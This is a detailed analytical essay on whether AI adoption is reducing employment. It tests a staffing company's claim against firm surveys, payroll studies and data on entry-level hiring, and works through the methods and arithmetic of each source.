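If AI eliminates jobs, it should do so first at the firms that use it. Adecco Group believes those firms keep their staff. In its press release, it cites a study from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) as suggesting that firms with AI become more productive "without the technology replacing labor in the short term". Adecco doesn't name the study, but the wording closely follows the abstract of *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026). Two of the six authors work at the BIS and four at the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. The BIS publishes working papers like this one without endorsing their conclusions.

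### European firms and their American lookalikes

Every year the European Investment Bank interviews senior managers at about 12,000 non-financial firms across the EU and, since 2019, at 800 in the United States. Aldasoro and colleagues matched the answers from 2019 to 2024 with company accounts. They counted a firm as an adopter if it used "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in at least part of the business.

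Adopters sold about 16% more per employee than other firms of similar size and age in the same country, industry and year. That doesn't show that AI made them productive, because adopters also invest more, innovate more and keep a closer eye on their own performance. To separate cause from correlation, the economists set aside what each European firm did about AI and looked at similar American firms instead:

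1. For each European firm, they found the five most similar American firms in the same industry and size class. They judged similarity by investment per employee, recent issues of shares or bonds, new products or processes, and whether managers tracked results against formal targets.
2. If at least three of the five used AI, they counted the European firm as an adopter, whatever it really did.
3. They then compared these "adopters" with other European firms, allowing for differences in assets, investment, profits and debt as well as size, age, country, industry and year.

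The reasoning is that a keen chief executive in Lyon may buy AI and also run a better company, but does not influence whether firms in Texas use AI.

| Difference between adopters and other firms | By the firm's own use of AI | By its American lookalikes' use |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee | +3% | +4% |
| Number of employees | +8% | −1% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Pay per employee | +7% | +3% |

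Adecco's sentence fairly summarizes the right-hand column. But the estimated 1.2% fall in employment has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the result is consistent with anything from an average loss of 30 jobs per 1,000 to a gain of eight. The study found no evidence that AI replaced workers, which is slightly weaker than finding evidence that AI did not replace them.

Using lookalikes doesn't fully settle whether AI is the cause either. An innovative, closely managed European firm is matched with similar American firms, which are more likely to use AI, so it counts as an adopter. The economists don't adjust separately for innovation or management in the last step, so some of the 4% could come from being well run.

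The size classes are another weakness because they depend on the number of employees (5 to 9, 10 to 49, 50 to 249, and 250 or more). If AI led a firm to shrink from 260 people to 200, the method would compare it with medium-sized firms instead of large ones, and the estimate would miss much of the loss.

The biggest limitation, though, is the study's definition of AI, which includes machine learning, big data analytics and software that automates routine office steps. Most of the survey years also came before ChatGPT. The study is decent evidence about what happened when European firms adopted this older mix of tools, but very weak evidence about firms that hand work to AI agents in 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues call the longer-term effects uncertain.

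The productivity gain was about 8% at large firms and 4% at medium-sized ones, while firms with fewer than 50 employees showed no significant gain.

### American firms that spend heavily on AI

A newer study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), avoids the problem of definition by looking at what firms pay for. It combines payment records from Ramp, which handles company cards and bills, with staff numbers that Revelio Labs estimates from online career profiles. It covers 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and 5,633 did.

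The economists sorted adopters by how much they spent per employee in those first three months. The top third averaged about $34 a month and the rest about $3. They then compared each group with firms that had not yet adopted AI but would later do so at a similar level. If an early adopter grows from 100 people to 115 while a later one grows from 100 to 105 in the same months, the estimated effect is about ten percentage points.

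By this estimate, heavy spenders employed an average of 10.2% more people over the first 24 months after adoption than they otherwise would have. Lighter spenders showed no detectable change. Customer service staff at the heavy spenders grew by about 6%, although customer service is among the jobs people most expect AI to take.

The 10% figure has been popular with people who doubt that AI will destroy jobs, but it describes very small companies. Heavy spenders had about 27 employees on average and lighter spenders about 193. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

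heavy spenders: 1,664 firms × 26.7 employees × 10.2% ≈ 4,500 jobs gained

lighter spenders: 3,969 firms × 193.4 employees × 0.6% ≈ 4,600 jobs lost

The 0.6% fall is well within the margin of error, and the method doesn't give big firms more weight than small ones, so the result doesn't establish that AI eliminated 4,600 jobs at the lighter spenders. But the headline gain is so small in absolute terms that a loss too small to detect at the larger adopters would cancel it.

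It is also doubtful that AI caused the gain. The gap between heavy spenders and later adopters widened to about 57% after two years, although few firms had been adopters for that long. For a firm of 27 people, 57% means about 15 extra employees. At the average salary in this group, they would cost $1.9 million a year, and the firm's initial AI spending came to about $11,000 a year. I find it hard to believe

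 that the second sum brought about the first.

A more likely explanation is that AI adoption and hiring had the same cause. About a third of adopters had venture capital funding, compared with a tenth of the firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money tends to buy software and hire people in the same few months. Comparing early adopters with later ones doesn't remove this problem, because the later ones may also buy AI when they raise money. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge how much adopters differ from other firms, and in three of the eleven months they checked before adoption, heavy spenders' staff numbers had already diverged from those of the comparison group. When they split the results by industry, only the information sector, which includes software and media companies, showed a significant gain.

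The paper ends with advice to be sceptical of chief executives who blame layoffs on AI. That may be good advice, but a study of firms this size is weak support for it, because the companies making those announcements are often much larger, with tens of thousands of employees. According to The Irish Times, Simon herself thinks AI is behind much of the fall in hiring.

Her two positions are compatible, because AI can help one firm grow by taking customers from another. Suppose two rivals have 100 employees each, and one adopts AI, wins customers and grows to 105 while the other shrinks to 90. A study comparing them would find that staff growth was 15 percentage points higher at the adopter, even though the two firms together had lost five jobs. Any study that compares adopters with other firms, including the one Adecco cites, can miss an overall loss of jobs in this way.

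### What executives and workers report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years.

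Over the next three years, however, the executives expected AI to cut their workforce by an average of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a cut of 1.2%, and British executives expected 1.4%, up from 0.8% in early 2025. Some of the British firms that expected cuts were asked a follow-up question. They expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, which Challenger's layoff reports would not count.

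The 0.7% depends partly on how the economists turned answers into numbers. Executives chose between five options, and Yotzov and colleagues counted any cut of more than 5% as 7.5%. An executive who planned to halve the workforce would have counted the same as one who planned to trim it by 6%. Eight per cent of firms expected a cut in this top category, and 18% expected a smaller one:

0.08 × 7.5% + 0.18 × 2.5% = 1.05%

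Firms that expected AI to add jobs brought the average expected cut down to about 0.7%. If the 8% had meant cuts of 20%, the average would have been about 1.7%. To settle this, a survey would have to let executives give their own figure.

These executives have predicted their own sales and staff numbers accurately a year ahead, but AI's effects over three years are harder to forecast. The survey also leaves out firms that don't exist yet, which may create some of the new jobs Adecco expects. American employees, asked the same question, thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives make the hiring decisions, so their answer probably deserves more weight.

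The survey also casts some doubt on the 4% productivity gain in the BIS paper. If 69% of firms use AI, as the executives reported, and each of those firms gained 4%, the average gain across all firms would be about 2.8%. The executives estimated it at 0.29%. The two studies cover different countries and define AI differently, and managers may not notice a gradual improvement, but these factors seem unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

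In a Danish study, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard linked data on which workers used AI to the firms employing them. According to SIEPR, they found that AI changed people's tasks and how they spent their time, but had not yet changed their employment, hours or earnings. Looking at whole workplaces is useful because a study of individual users would miss the people a firm never hired. The main weakness is that the results are old. Yotzov and colleagues describe them as near zero "as of 2024", when the tools were mostly chatbots and could do far less on their own than the agents of late 2026. Workers who took up chatbots early may also have been more capable or ambitious, and so had safer jobs anyway.

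### The Census question about employment

The US Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives the results:

| Survey period | AI increased employment | AI decreased employment | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

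About one firm in twenty reported an effect, with gains and losses almost equal, and the share was slightly lower in the later survey. The economist Tabarrok titled the post "So Far, So Good".

The percentages presumably refer to firms that use AI. Only about 5% of all firms did so at the time of the first survey, so 5.4% of all firms can't have felt an effect. As a share of all firms, the numbers look different:

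early 2024: 5.4% of 5% ≈ 0.3% of all firms

early 2026: 4.3% of 18% ≈ 0.8% of all firms

The number of firms reporting an effect therefore more than doubled, partly because a broader question about AI use raised the 18% figure. The effect is still rare, and it became less common among AI users, perhaps because many new users were only trying AI out.

The total number of jobs can also change when equal numbers of firms add and cut staff. If 100 small firms each hired one person because of AI and 100 large firms each cut 50, the Census result would be balanced, but a net 4,900 jobs would be gone. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar across firm sizes, which makes such an extreme case unlikely, but the question records only the direction of the change.

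### Surveys that do find cuts

Larger companies are more pessimistic about staff numbers in several other surveys. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 American executives and found little sign of an overall decline in staff numbers in the near term. But larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest gains. Routine clerical work was shrinking, and demand for skilled technical staff was growing relative to it.

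The financial data company S&P Global found that firms reporting staff cuts because of AI had begun to outnumber those reporting gains. Its measure is the percentage of firms that say AI increased their staff minus the percentage that say AI reduced it. The previous report put the result at zero or slightly above. In the latest one it was −5 points for the past year, with −2 points forecast for 2026. The measure counts firms, not jobs, so −5 points doesn't mean that employment fell by 5%. If 20% of firms report fewer staff and 15% report more, the result is −5 regardless of how many jobs each firm cut or added.

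This is the clearest evidence against Adecco's claim among the surveys of firms, but it is modest. Respondents judged for themselves what AI had caused, and managers who have read a lot about AI layoffs may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The forecast of −2 was also milder than the previous year's result, which would be odd if AI were starting to replace people in earnest.

Firms can also cut freelancers, who aren't counted in the staff numbers above. Kharazian and colleagues cite earlier work by their co-author Stevens on firms that spent heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT. Those firms later adopted AI more intensively and spent less on freelancers. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI. This finding may be relevant to Adecco's own business, since it places temporary workers with clients.

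### Where Adecco's two adoption figures come from

Adecco gives two conflicting figures for the share of American firms that have integrated AI into core workflows at scale, 18% and fewer than one in ten, and gives no source for either.

Adecco's 18% figure almost certainly comes from the Census Bureau. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Adecco is wrong to describe this as integration into core workflows at scale, because a firm whose owner used a chatbot to write an advert would also count. Adecco's figure of 20% for European firms is so similar that it probably also measures any use at all.

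"Fewer than one in ten" is harder to trace. It may come from an older version of the same survey. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and then it broadened the question to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old wording, the rate was around 9% in mid-2025 and about 10% by the end of the year. Using AI to produce what a company sells is closer to "core workflows", although the question didn't cover scale. If this is the source, Adecco quoted two versions of one survey as though they measured the same thing. The other possibility is a separate study of firms that have gone beyond pilot projects, in which case the lower figure is accurate and the 18% is a mistake.

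Either way, the lower figure fits the description better. SIEPR reports that even among firms that have adopted AI, most use it in only one or two functions, or use it more widely but rarely.

The 18% was also a little out of date by July. TechInformed reports that a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper puts the rate at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. By early October it had reached 24.6%, up from 17.3% the previous November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That was higher than firms had expected between December and May, when 20 to 23% thought they would be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

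### Why surveys range from 20% to over 80%

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ enormously, mostly because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | about 10%, late 2025 |
| Census Bureau, new question | Firms using AI in any business function | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| Bonney and colleagues | The same, with firms weighted by number of employees | 32%, around the end of 2025 |
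| Survey of workers | Workers using generative AI for their job | 41%, November 2025 |
| Ramp | Ramp's customers paying for AI | over 50%, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | American firms using any of several AI technologies | 78%, November 2025 |

Simply weighting firms by their number of employees makes a big difference to the measured rate of AI adoption. If nine firms have five employees each, a tenth has 155, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 78% of employees work for a firm that does. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, far above the rate for all firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figures with a survey of workers, which counts people who may be using a chatbot without their employer's knowledge.

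The adoption figure in the executive survey is high partly because Yotzov and colleagues asked about a wide range of technologies, including robotics, image processing and autonomous vehicles. Only 41% of firms across the four countries used language models to generate text, which is what most people now mean by AI at work. SIEPR's figure of over 80% also comes from American executives, but it appears to be the share of employees whose firm uses some AI, and many of those employees may never use it themselves.

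Technology firms make up a larger share of Ramp's customers than of American businesses in general. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) wrongly presents the Ramp figure as covering more than half of "all businesses".

None of these rates is ideal for judging Adecco's claim, because a firm that pays for ten chatbot subscriptions and a firm that has rebuilt its claims department around AI agents each count as one user. The effect on employment depends on how much work AI does, which hardly anyone measures.

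### Two readings of low adoption

Adecco writes that low adoption leaves "significant room for further workforce transformation". This is a reasonable business judgement, since most firms are still far from fully adopting AI.

But the same figures weaken Adecco's evidence. Suppose that firms which rely heavily on AI cut their staff by 10%, and that such firms employ 2% of all workers:

0.02 × 10% = 0.2% of all jobs

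A loss that small would be very hard to find in national statistics. If heavy use then spread to firms employing half of all workers, and those firms made cuts of the same size, the loss would be 5%, or about 33 million jobs across the OECD. Stable employment figures during the first stage would therefore be no reason to expect employment to stay stable as heavy use spreads. The 10% and 2% figures are both invented.

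The best argument for Adecco's claim is that the heaviest AI users studied so far have not shrunk. In the Ramp data they grew, and in the BIS paper the large firms with the biggest productivity gains belonged to a group of adopters with no detectable job losses. Anyone predicting a collapse has to explain this evidence. But "heavy" spending in the Ramp study meant about $34 per employee a month, or roughly 0.3% of the average salary at those firms. A company replacing people with AI agents would probably spend much more.

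AI adoption is rising fast enough for better evidence to arrive fairly soon. If the Census rate kept climbing at the past year's pace, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029. Among the largest employers, which are the ones that expect to cut jobs, 40% already use it.

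## Entry-level jobs

British firms that expect AI to shrink their workforce plan to do so mostly by hiring fewer people, which matters most to people who don't have a job yet. Adecco's Machuel acknowledged in July that some entry-level jobs were disappearing, and in November he wrote in Fortune that entry-level hiring in AI-exposed office work was "under real pressure", particularly in software and customer service. There is still dispute over how large the losses are, how much AI has to do with them, and whether employers will reverse them.

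### Why AI could hurt beginners or help them

Junior office staff do a lot of routine written work, such as summarising documents, fixing simple code and answering common questions. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, distinguish codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Language models learn from text, so they are strong on codified knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate brings to a job. An insurance adjuster with fifteen years' experience also knows things that nobody has written down, such as which builders pad their invoices.

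Experiments suggest the opposite. SIEPR describes a study of a large call centre in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% more issues per hour, while the most skilled agents became no more productive and the quality of their answers fell slightly. The assistant narrowed the gap between beginners and veterans, which ought to make beginners more attractive to hire.

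Suppose a novice resolves 20 queries a day and an experienced agent 30, and AI lifts the novice to 26. The novice now does 87% as much as the experienced agent instead of 67%, probably for much lower pay. But a team of ten novices and ten experienced agents can now handle 560 queries a day instead of 500. If customers still send 500, the company has about two more people than it needs, and the easiest way to reduce staff is to leave the next two vacancies unfilled, which are usually entry-level jobs.

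*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) sets out a theory that fits both findings. Software takes over some of juniors' simple tasks and speeds up the rest, so an employer needs fewer juniors. It can also make juniors capable of taking over some work from senior staff. Only this last effect raises demand for juniors, so they lose out unless it is large. The call-centre study measured how fast people worked at jobs they already had, which is weak evidence of how many beginners the company would hire the following year.

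### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs the payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort employees into six age groups, the youngest 22 to 25, and occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

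Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Dividing one by the other gives the headline figure:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% below

Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind that of their age group in other occupations by 19%. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that 19% of the exposed jobs have disappeared. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations rose by about 10%.

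The loss is also small beside total employment. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month. About 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed fifths:

0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.009, or 0.9% of all jobs in the sample

Even if AI caused the whole gap and none of the missing young workers found another job, total employment in the sample would be less than 1% lower. The employment rate Adecco cites can therefore stay near its record while young people who want to be programmers struggle to find work.

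Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. Young people were leaving or losing their jobs less often than before, including in highly exposed occupations. Challenger's layoff reports would therefore show almost none of this.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's published data on whether users of its model Claude hand over whole tasks or work through them with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over tasks, and the link weakened steadily with age. There was no such decline in occupations where users mostly work with Claude. High interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. Base pay hardly changed in either kind of occupation, though the payroll figures exclude bonuses and shares.

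According to the lab's October 2026 update, employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI shrank over the past year by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men. But it also shrank by 3.6% for young women in the least exposed fifth, where AI can do little of the work, so something besides AI is also reducing young women's employment.

### What the later versions changed

The first two versions of the payroll study estimated the relative decline at 13% and 16%. Both compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm, so that a company-wide hiring freeze would not count as an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported in a note on that method, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that the decline became notable only in 2024. They accepted that at least part of the earlier fall had other causes.

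This made AI a more believable cause of the later decline. Hardly any company could have replaced its juniors with a chatbot in the winter of 2022, but by 2024 the models were much better and more firms used them. The decline also sped up in the raw figures. Fortune (2026) reported that young people's employment in highly exposed occupations had been falling by more than 4% a year since April 2024, compared with 2.8% a year before that.

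The August 2026 revision makes the 2024 date less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupation codes where they could. The within-firm estimates were sensitive to these changes. They are still negative, but their precision depends on which firms are included. The economists now lead with the raw gap of 19%, which requires no statistical model but does not adjust for other factors. That gap has widened from 15% in July 2025.

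Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Occupations exposed to AI employ far more graduates than the rest. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it fell from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Graduates may be struggling for another reason, such as what they missed at school and college during the pandemic. Or AI may compete with the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

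The 19% also can't be assumed to hold for the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. The two sources nearly agree in professional services, information and finance, at 21 and 23 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. The decline among young office workers in the first three industries therefore looks real, but its size across the economy is unknown.

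### Similar declines in other data

Hosseini and Lichtinger used online résumés covering about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work. The 10,433 adopters had about 16% of the jobs in the data.

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) uses Census Bureau employment records, which avoid the doubts about who uses ADP or LinkedIn. The records don't list occupations, so Tucker had to sort workers by industry and state.

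In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London compared firms whose staff were more exposed to AI with firms whose staff were less exposed. *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, summarises the results. In Sweden, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues had monthly payroll declarations for the entire workforce, which are among the best data available on this subject.

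| Study | Whose employment | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Junior staff at US firms adopting AI, against other firms | about 9% after six quarters |
| Tucker | Americans aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of industries, by state | 12% after ten quarters |
| Klein Teeselink, in Bank Underground | All staff at highly exposed UK firms | 4.5%, almost all of it junior |
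| Lodefalk and colleagues | Swedes aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, against other jobs at the same employer | 5.5% by early 2025 |

The American résumé study seems to conflict with the Ramp study, in which companies that spent heavily on AI grew. But those companies were very small, while the AI adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's résumé study are much larger than the typical firm. Small firms may be using AI to grow while big ones use it to hire fewer juniors.

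The weak point in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study is that junior employment at firms that adopted AI began to fall in early 2023, which is implausibly soon for software to have taken over the work. They suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they *expected* AI to do, but they can't test this directly. If they are right, and the managers expected too much of AI, some of the jobs will come back.

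Tucker found that the rate at which exposed industries hired young people had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate recovered because those industries now employed fewer young people. An employer that has 100 young workers and hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40%. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 35, the rate is still about 40%, but it hires five fewer young people a year.

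British estimates of the fall in job adverts vary widely. Bank Underground cites research that put adverts in exposed occupations 5.5% below their earlier trend by mid-2025. King's College London (2025) reported that Klein Teeselink found a 23.4% fall in adverts for highly exposed roles, along with a 6.3% drop in advertised pay. The fourfold difference suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the method used, so neither deserves much weight alone.

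Finland is the exception. Researchers there used a design close to the Swedish one and found no comparable effect. When Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted their Swedish data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations, the decline barely changed. They suggest that vocational training may steer young Finns towards jobs less exposed to AI, but the reason for the difference is not known.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

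Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that higher interest rates caused most of the decline in entry-level hiring. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but their evidence on timing is good. Job adverts in the most exposed American occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve started raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Adverts for junior and senior posts then fell roughly in parallel.

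They also show how a hiring freeze that applies to all ages can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, from 400 to 300, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size because as many people age into it as out of it.

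The hiring freeze of 2022 probably explains some of the early decline, but less of the gap in 2026. About nine in ten people aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 had not yet turned 22 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the freeze cannot itself have kept them out. Employers must still have been hiring few beginners from 2023 onwards, including during a period when interest rates were falling.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Their 18-point gap barely changed when they allowed for that sensitivity. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss the effect of higher interest rates on software companies. Tucker, using a different method, attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline, or about 3 of the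 12 points, to monetary policy.

The Swedish evidence best separates the effect of AI from that of higher interest rates. Sweden's central bank raised rates in April 2022, and job adverts began falling at once, with those for occupations exposed to AI falling about 12% further than others. The release of ChatGPT had no clear additional effect on adverts. Yet young workers lost ground to older colleagues within the same employers, which higher interest rates alone don't easily explain.

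The strongest evidence for an early start is in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026, revised in October). They calculated the risk of claiming unemployment benefit in each group of occupations. In exposed occupations, the risk began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Once they allowed exposed occupations to respond more strongly to interest rates, accounting for the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. They also found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, a decline that also began before ChatGPT.

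However, their unemployment data cover only people who have lost a job and can claim benefits. The data leave out graduates who have not found a first job, and the payroll studies find that the damage is in hiring. The graduate data do cover first jobs, but only those that started by December 2024.

Pandemic over-hiring accounts for another part of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed ones since its peak in mid-2020. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019.

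Remote work is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home, so employers may prefer people who already know the job, and AI can do most of the work that people can do from home. SIEPR cites evidence that hiring in remote-friendly occupations shifted towards experienced workers after the pandemic. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15, and exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, follow the same pattern. But other researchers, using online profiles, found that remote work explained much of the link with AI, a result that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce with their own data.

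AI probably explains little of the decline before 2024 and a fair part of it since, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### Unemployment among recent graduates

Unemployment among recent American graduates rose from 4.0% to 5.6% in the three years to early 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures reported by SIEPR. This is a poor job market but not a collapse, and a degree still helps. In earlier New York Fed figures that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite, the rate was 4.8% for recent graduates aged 22 to 27 and 7.4% for everyone of that age.

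The rate also can't show how many graduates have found the kind of work they trained for.

Economists who study young people's unemployment tend to treat AI as a secondary cause. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, names the low rate of hiring across the economy as a major cause of graduates' trouble. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, Rodgers and Kassens considered several causes together, including fewer vacancies overall, the decline of manufacturing and growing demand for AI skills. According to Higher Ed Dive, about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds was associated with the demand for AI skills. Employers may now be asking beginners for skills that few of them have, which is different from AI doing young people's work.

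### What Adecco's placements show

Machuel's November article adds Adecco's own data from 23 markets over nine months. Entry-level placements in AI-exposed functions fell by 2.2% from a year earlier, while "demand for highly skilled white-collar profiles" rose by 28%.

A fall of 2.2% sounds trivial, but Adecco's revenue was growing. If its placements as a whole grew by about 4%, roughly in line with revenue, then:

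0.978 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 0.94

Entry-level placements in exposed functions would have fallen about 6% behind the rest of the business. This figure is rough because revenue also rises with wages, but it is similar to the Swedish estimate.

The 28% rise is harder to interpret. Machuel refers to "placements" for juniors but "demand" for the highly skilled. These may be different measures, since a client can ask for an engineer and never get one. He also doesn't limit the skilled figure to AI-exposed functions. Adecco's units for engineers and for professional recruitment barely grew in the third quarter, and a 28% rise should have shown up there unless it started from a small number.

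Adecco's placements also depend on both employer demand and how well the company sells. If it took a large contract for accountants from Randstad, its skilled placements would rise even if no employer wanted more accountants. Many employers recruit graduates directly and don't appear in the figures. To be useful as evidence, the data would need to include the number of placements behind each percentage and the change in entry-level placements in functions with little exposure to AI. If those placements also fell by 2.2%, AI probably wouldn't explain the decline.

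Still, Adecco has an interest in playing down AI's effects, which makes the fall it reports among juniors more believable. City AM's *Goldman* reports similar findings from Goldman Sachs. Junior office workers were hit hardest, and call centres, advertising and management consulting were among the industries where employment was furthest below its usual trend.

### Where experienced staff would come from

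Adecco expects employers to relent mainly because they need juniors now to have experienced staff later. An Adecco personnel executive makes this argument in UNLEASH's *The CHRO mandate for hybrid labor markets* (2026), and Machuel said in November that several companies were already correcting their plans because they feared running short. Lodefalk and colleagues, who have no commercial interest in the matter, share this concern.

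The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the shortage would take years to arrive. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 experienced workers. Each year 50 leave and 50 juniors step up to replace them. If employers take on 19% fewer juniors, only about 40 step up, and the occupation loses 10 experienced workers a year:

after 10 years: 1,000 − (10 × 10) = 900

A shortage of experienced workers would start only when the missing juniors would have finished learning, and it would be easy to ignore for the first few years. It may never happen if AI lets each experienced worker do 11% more by then, since 900 people could do the work of 1,000. Machuel has to assume either that AI will keep replacing beginners without raising experienced workers' output much, or that demand for the work will grow. The payroll data fit his argument so far, because employers have been adding experienced staff in occupations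 exposed to AI.

A harder objection is that an employer can agree with all of this and still hire no juniors. Suppose a junior costs $50,000 a year in pay and training, and does routine work worth $45,000 a year. The employer loses $10,000 over two years of training. Once trained, the junior produces $15,000 a year more than her salary, so the employer recovers the loss in eight months.

Now software does most of the routine work for next to nothing, and the junior's contribution is worth only $25,000 a year. The employer loses $50,000 over two years and has to keep her for more than three years afterwards to recover it. A rival that trains nobody can offer her $10,000 a year more and still gain $5,000 a year, and she would be sensible to accept.

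The figures are invented, but they illustrate how AI could damage training even where everyone values experience. The dull work juniors did used to cover most of the cost of training them. Without that work, a firm has to invest in training people whom competitors can then hire away, so each firm would prefer that others do the training. An eventual shortage of experienced staff would raise their pay, but it would also give competitors more reason to poach them.

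So Machuel's argument is better as advice to employers as a group than as a forecast of what each will do. It is most convincing for large companies whose staff stay a long time, or whose work is so specialized that only they can train people for it.

### Redesigned jobs and retraining

Adecco proposes redesigning junior jobs around what AI does badly and retraining people as their tasks change. Other staffing companies agree. *AI is transforming entry-level work* (Beatove Moreale and Leliaert, 2026), co-written by Randstad's head of personnel, presents a framework for redesigning such jobs. It is based on the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Entry-Level Work* (2026), which reports that more than a third of young workers worldwide are in occupations with medium to high exposure to AI.

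Adecco relies on its yearly survey of workers as evidence that redesign works. The survey, conducted online in June and July 2026, covered 40,500 people in 36 countries. Of the workers involved in redesigning their own work, 96% said they were willing to adapt to change, compared with 29% of those not involved.

The gap is enormous, and it may have nothing to do with redesign. Imagine 1,000 workers, of whom 551 are willing to adapt whatever their employer does. Managers ask 390 people to help redesign their jobs and, naturally enough, pick keen ones. They choose 374 of the willing and 16 of the others:

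involved: 374 ÷ 390 ≈ 96% willing

not involved: 177 ÷ 610 ≈ 29% willing

This reproduces Adecco's result exactly, even though the redesign has not changed anyone's mind. Well-run companies might also be more likely to consult their staff and to keep them contented, and cheerful people may say yes to more survey questions. EconoTimes' *The Adecco Group Survey Links Job Redesign to AI Adaptability* (2026) points out that the survey does not establish cause and that Adecco's announcement left out how many people were in each group.

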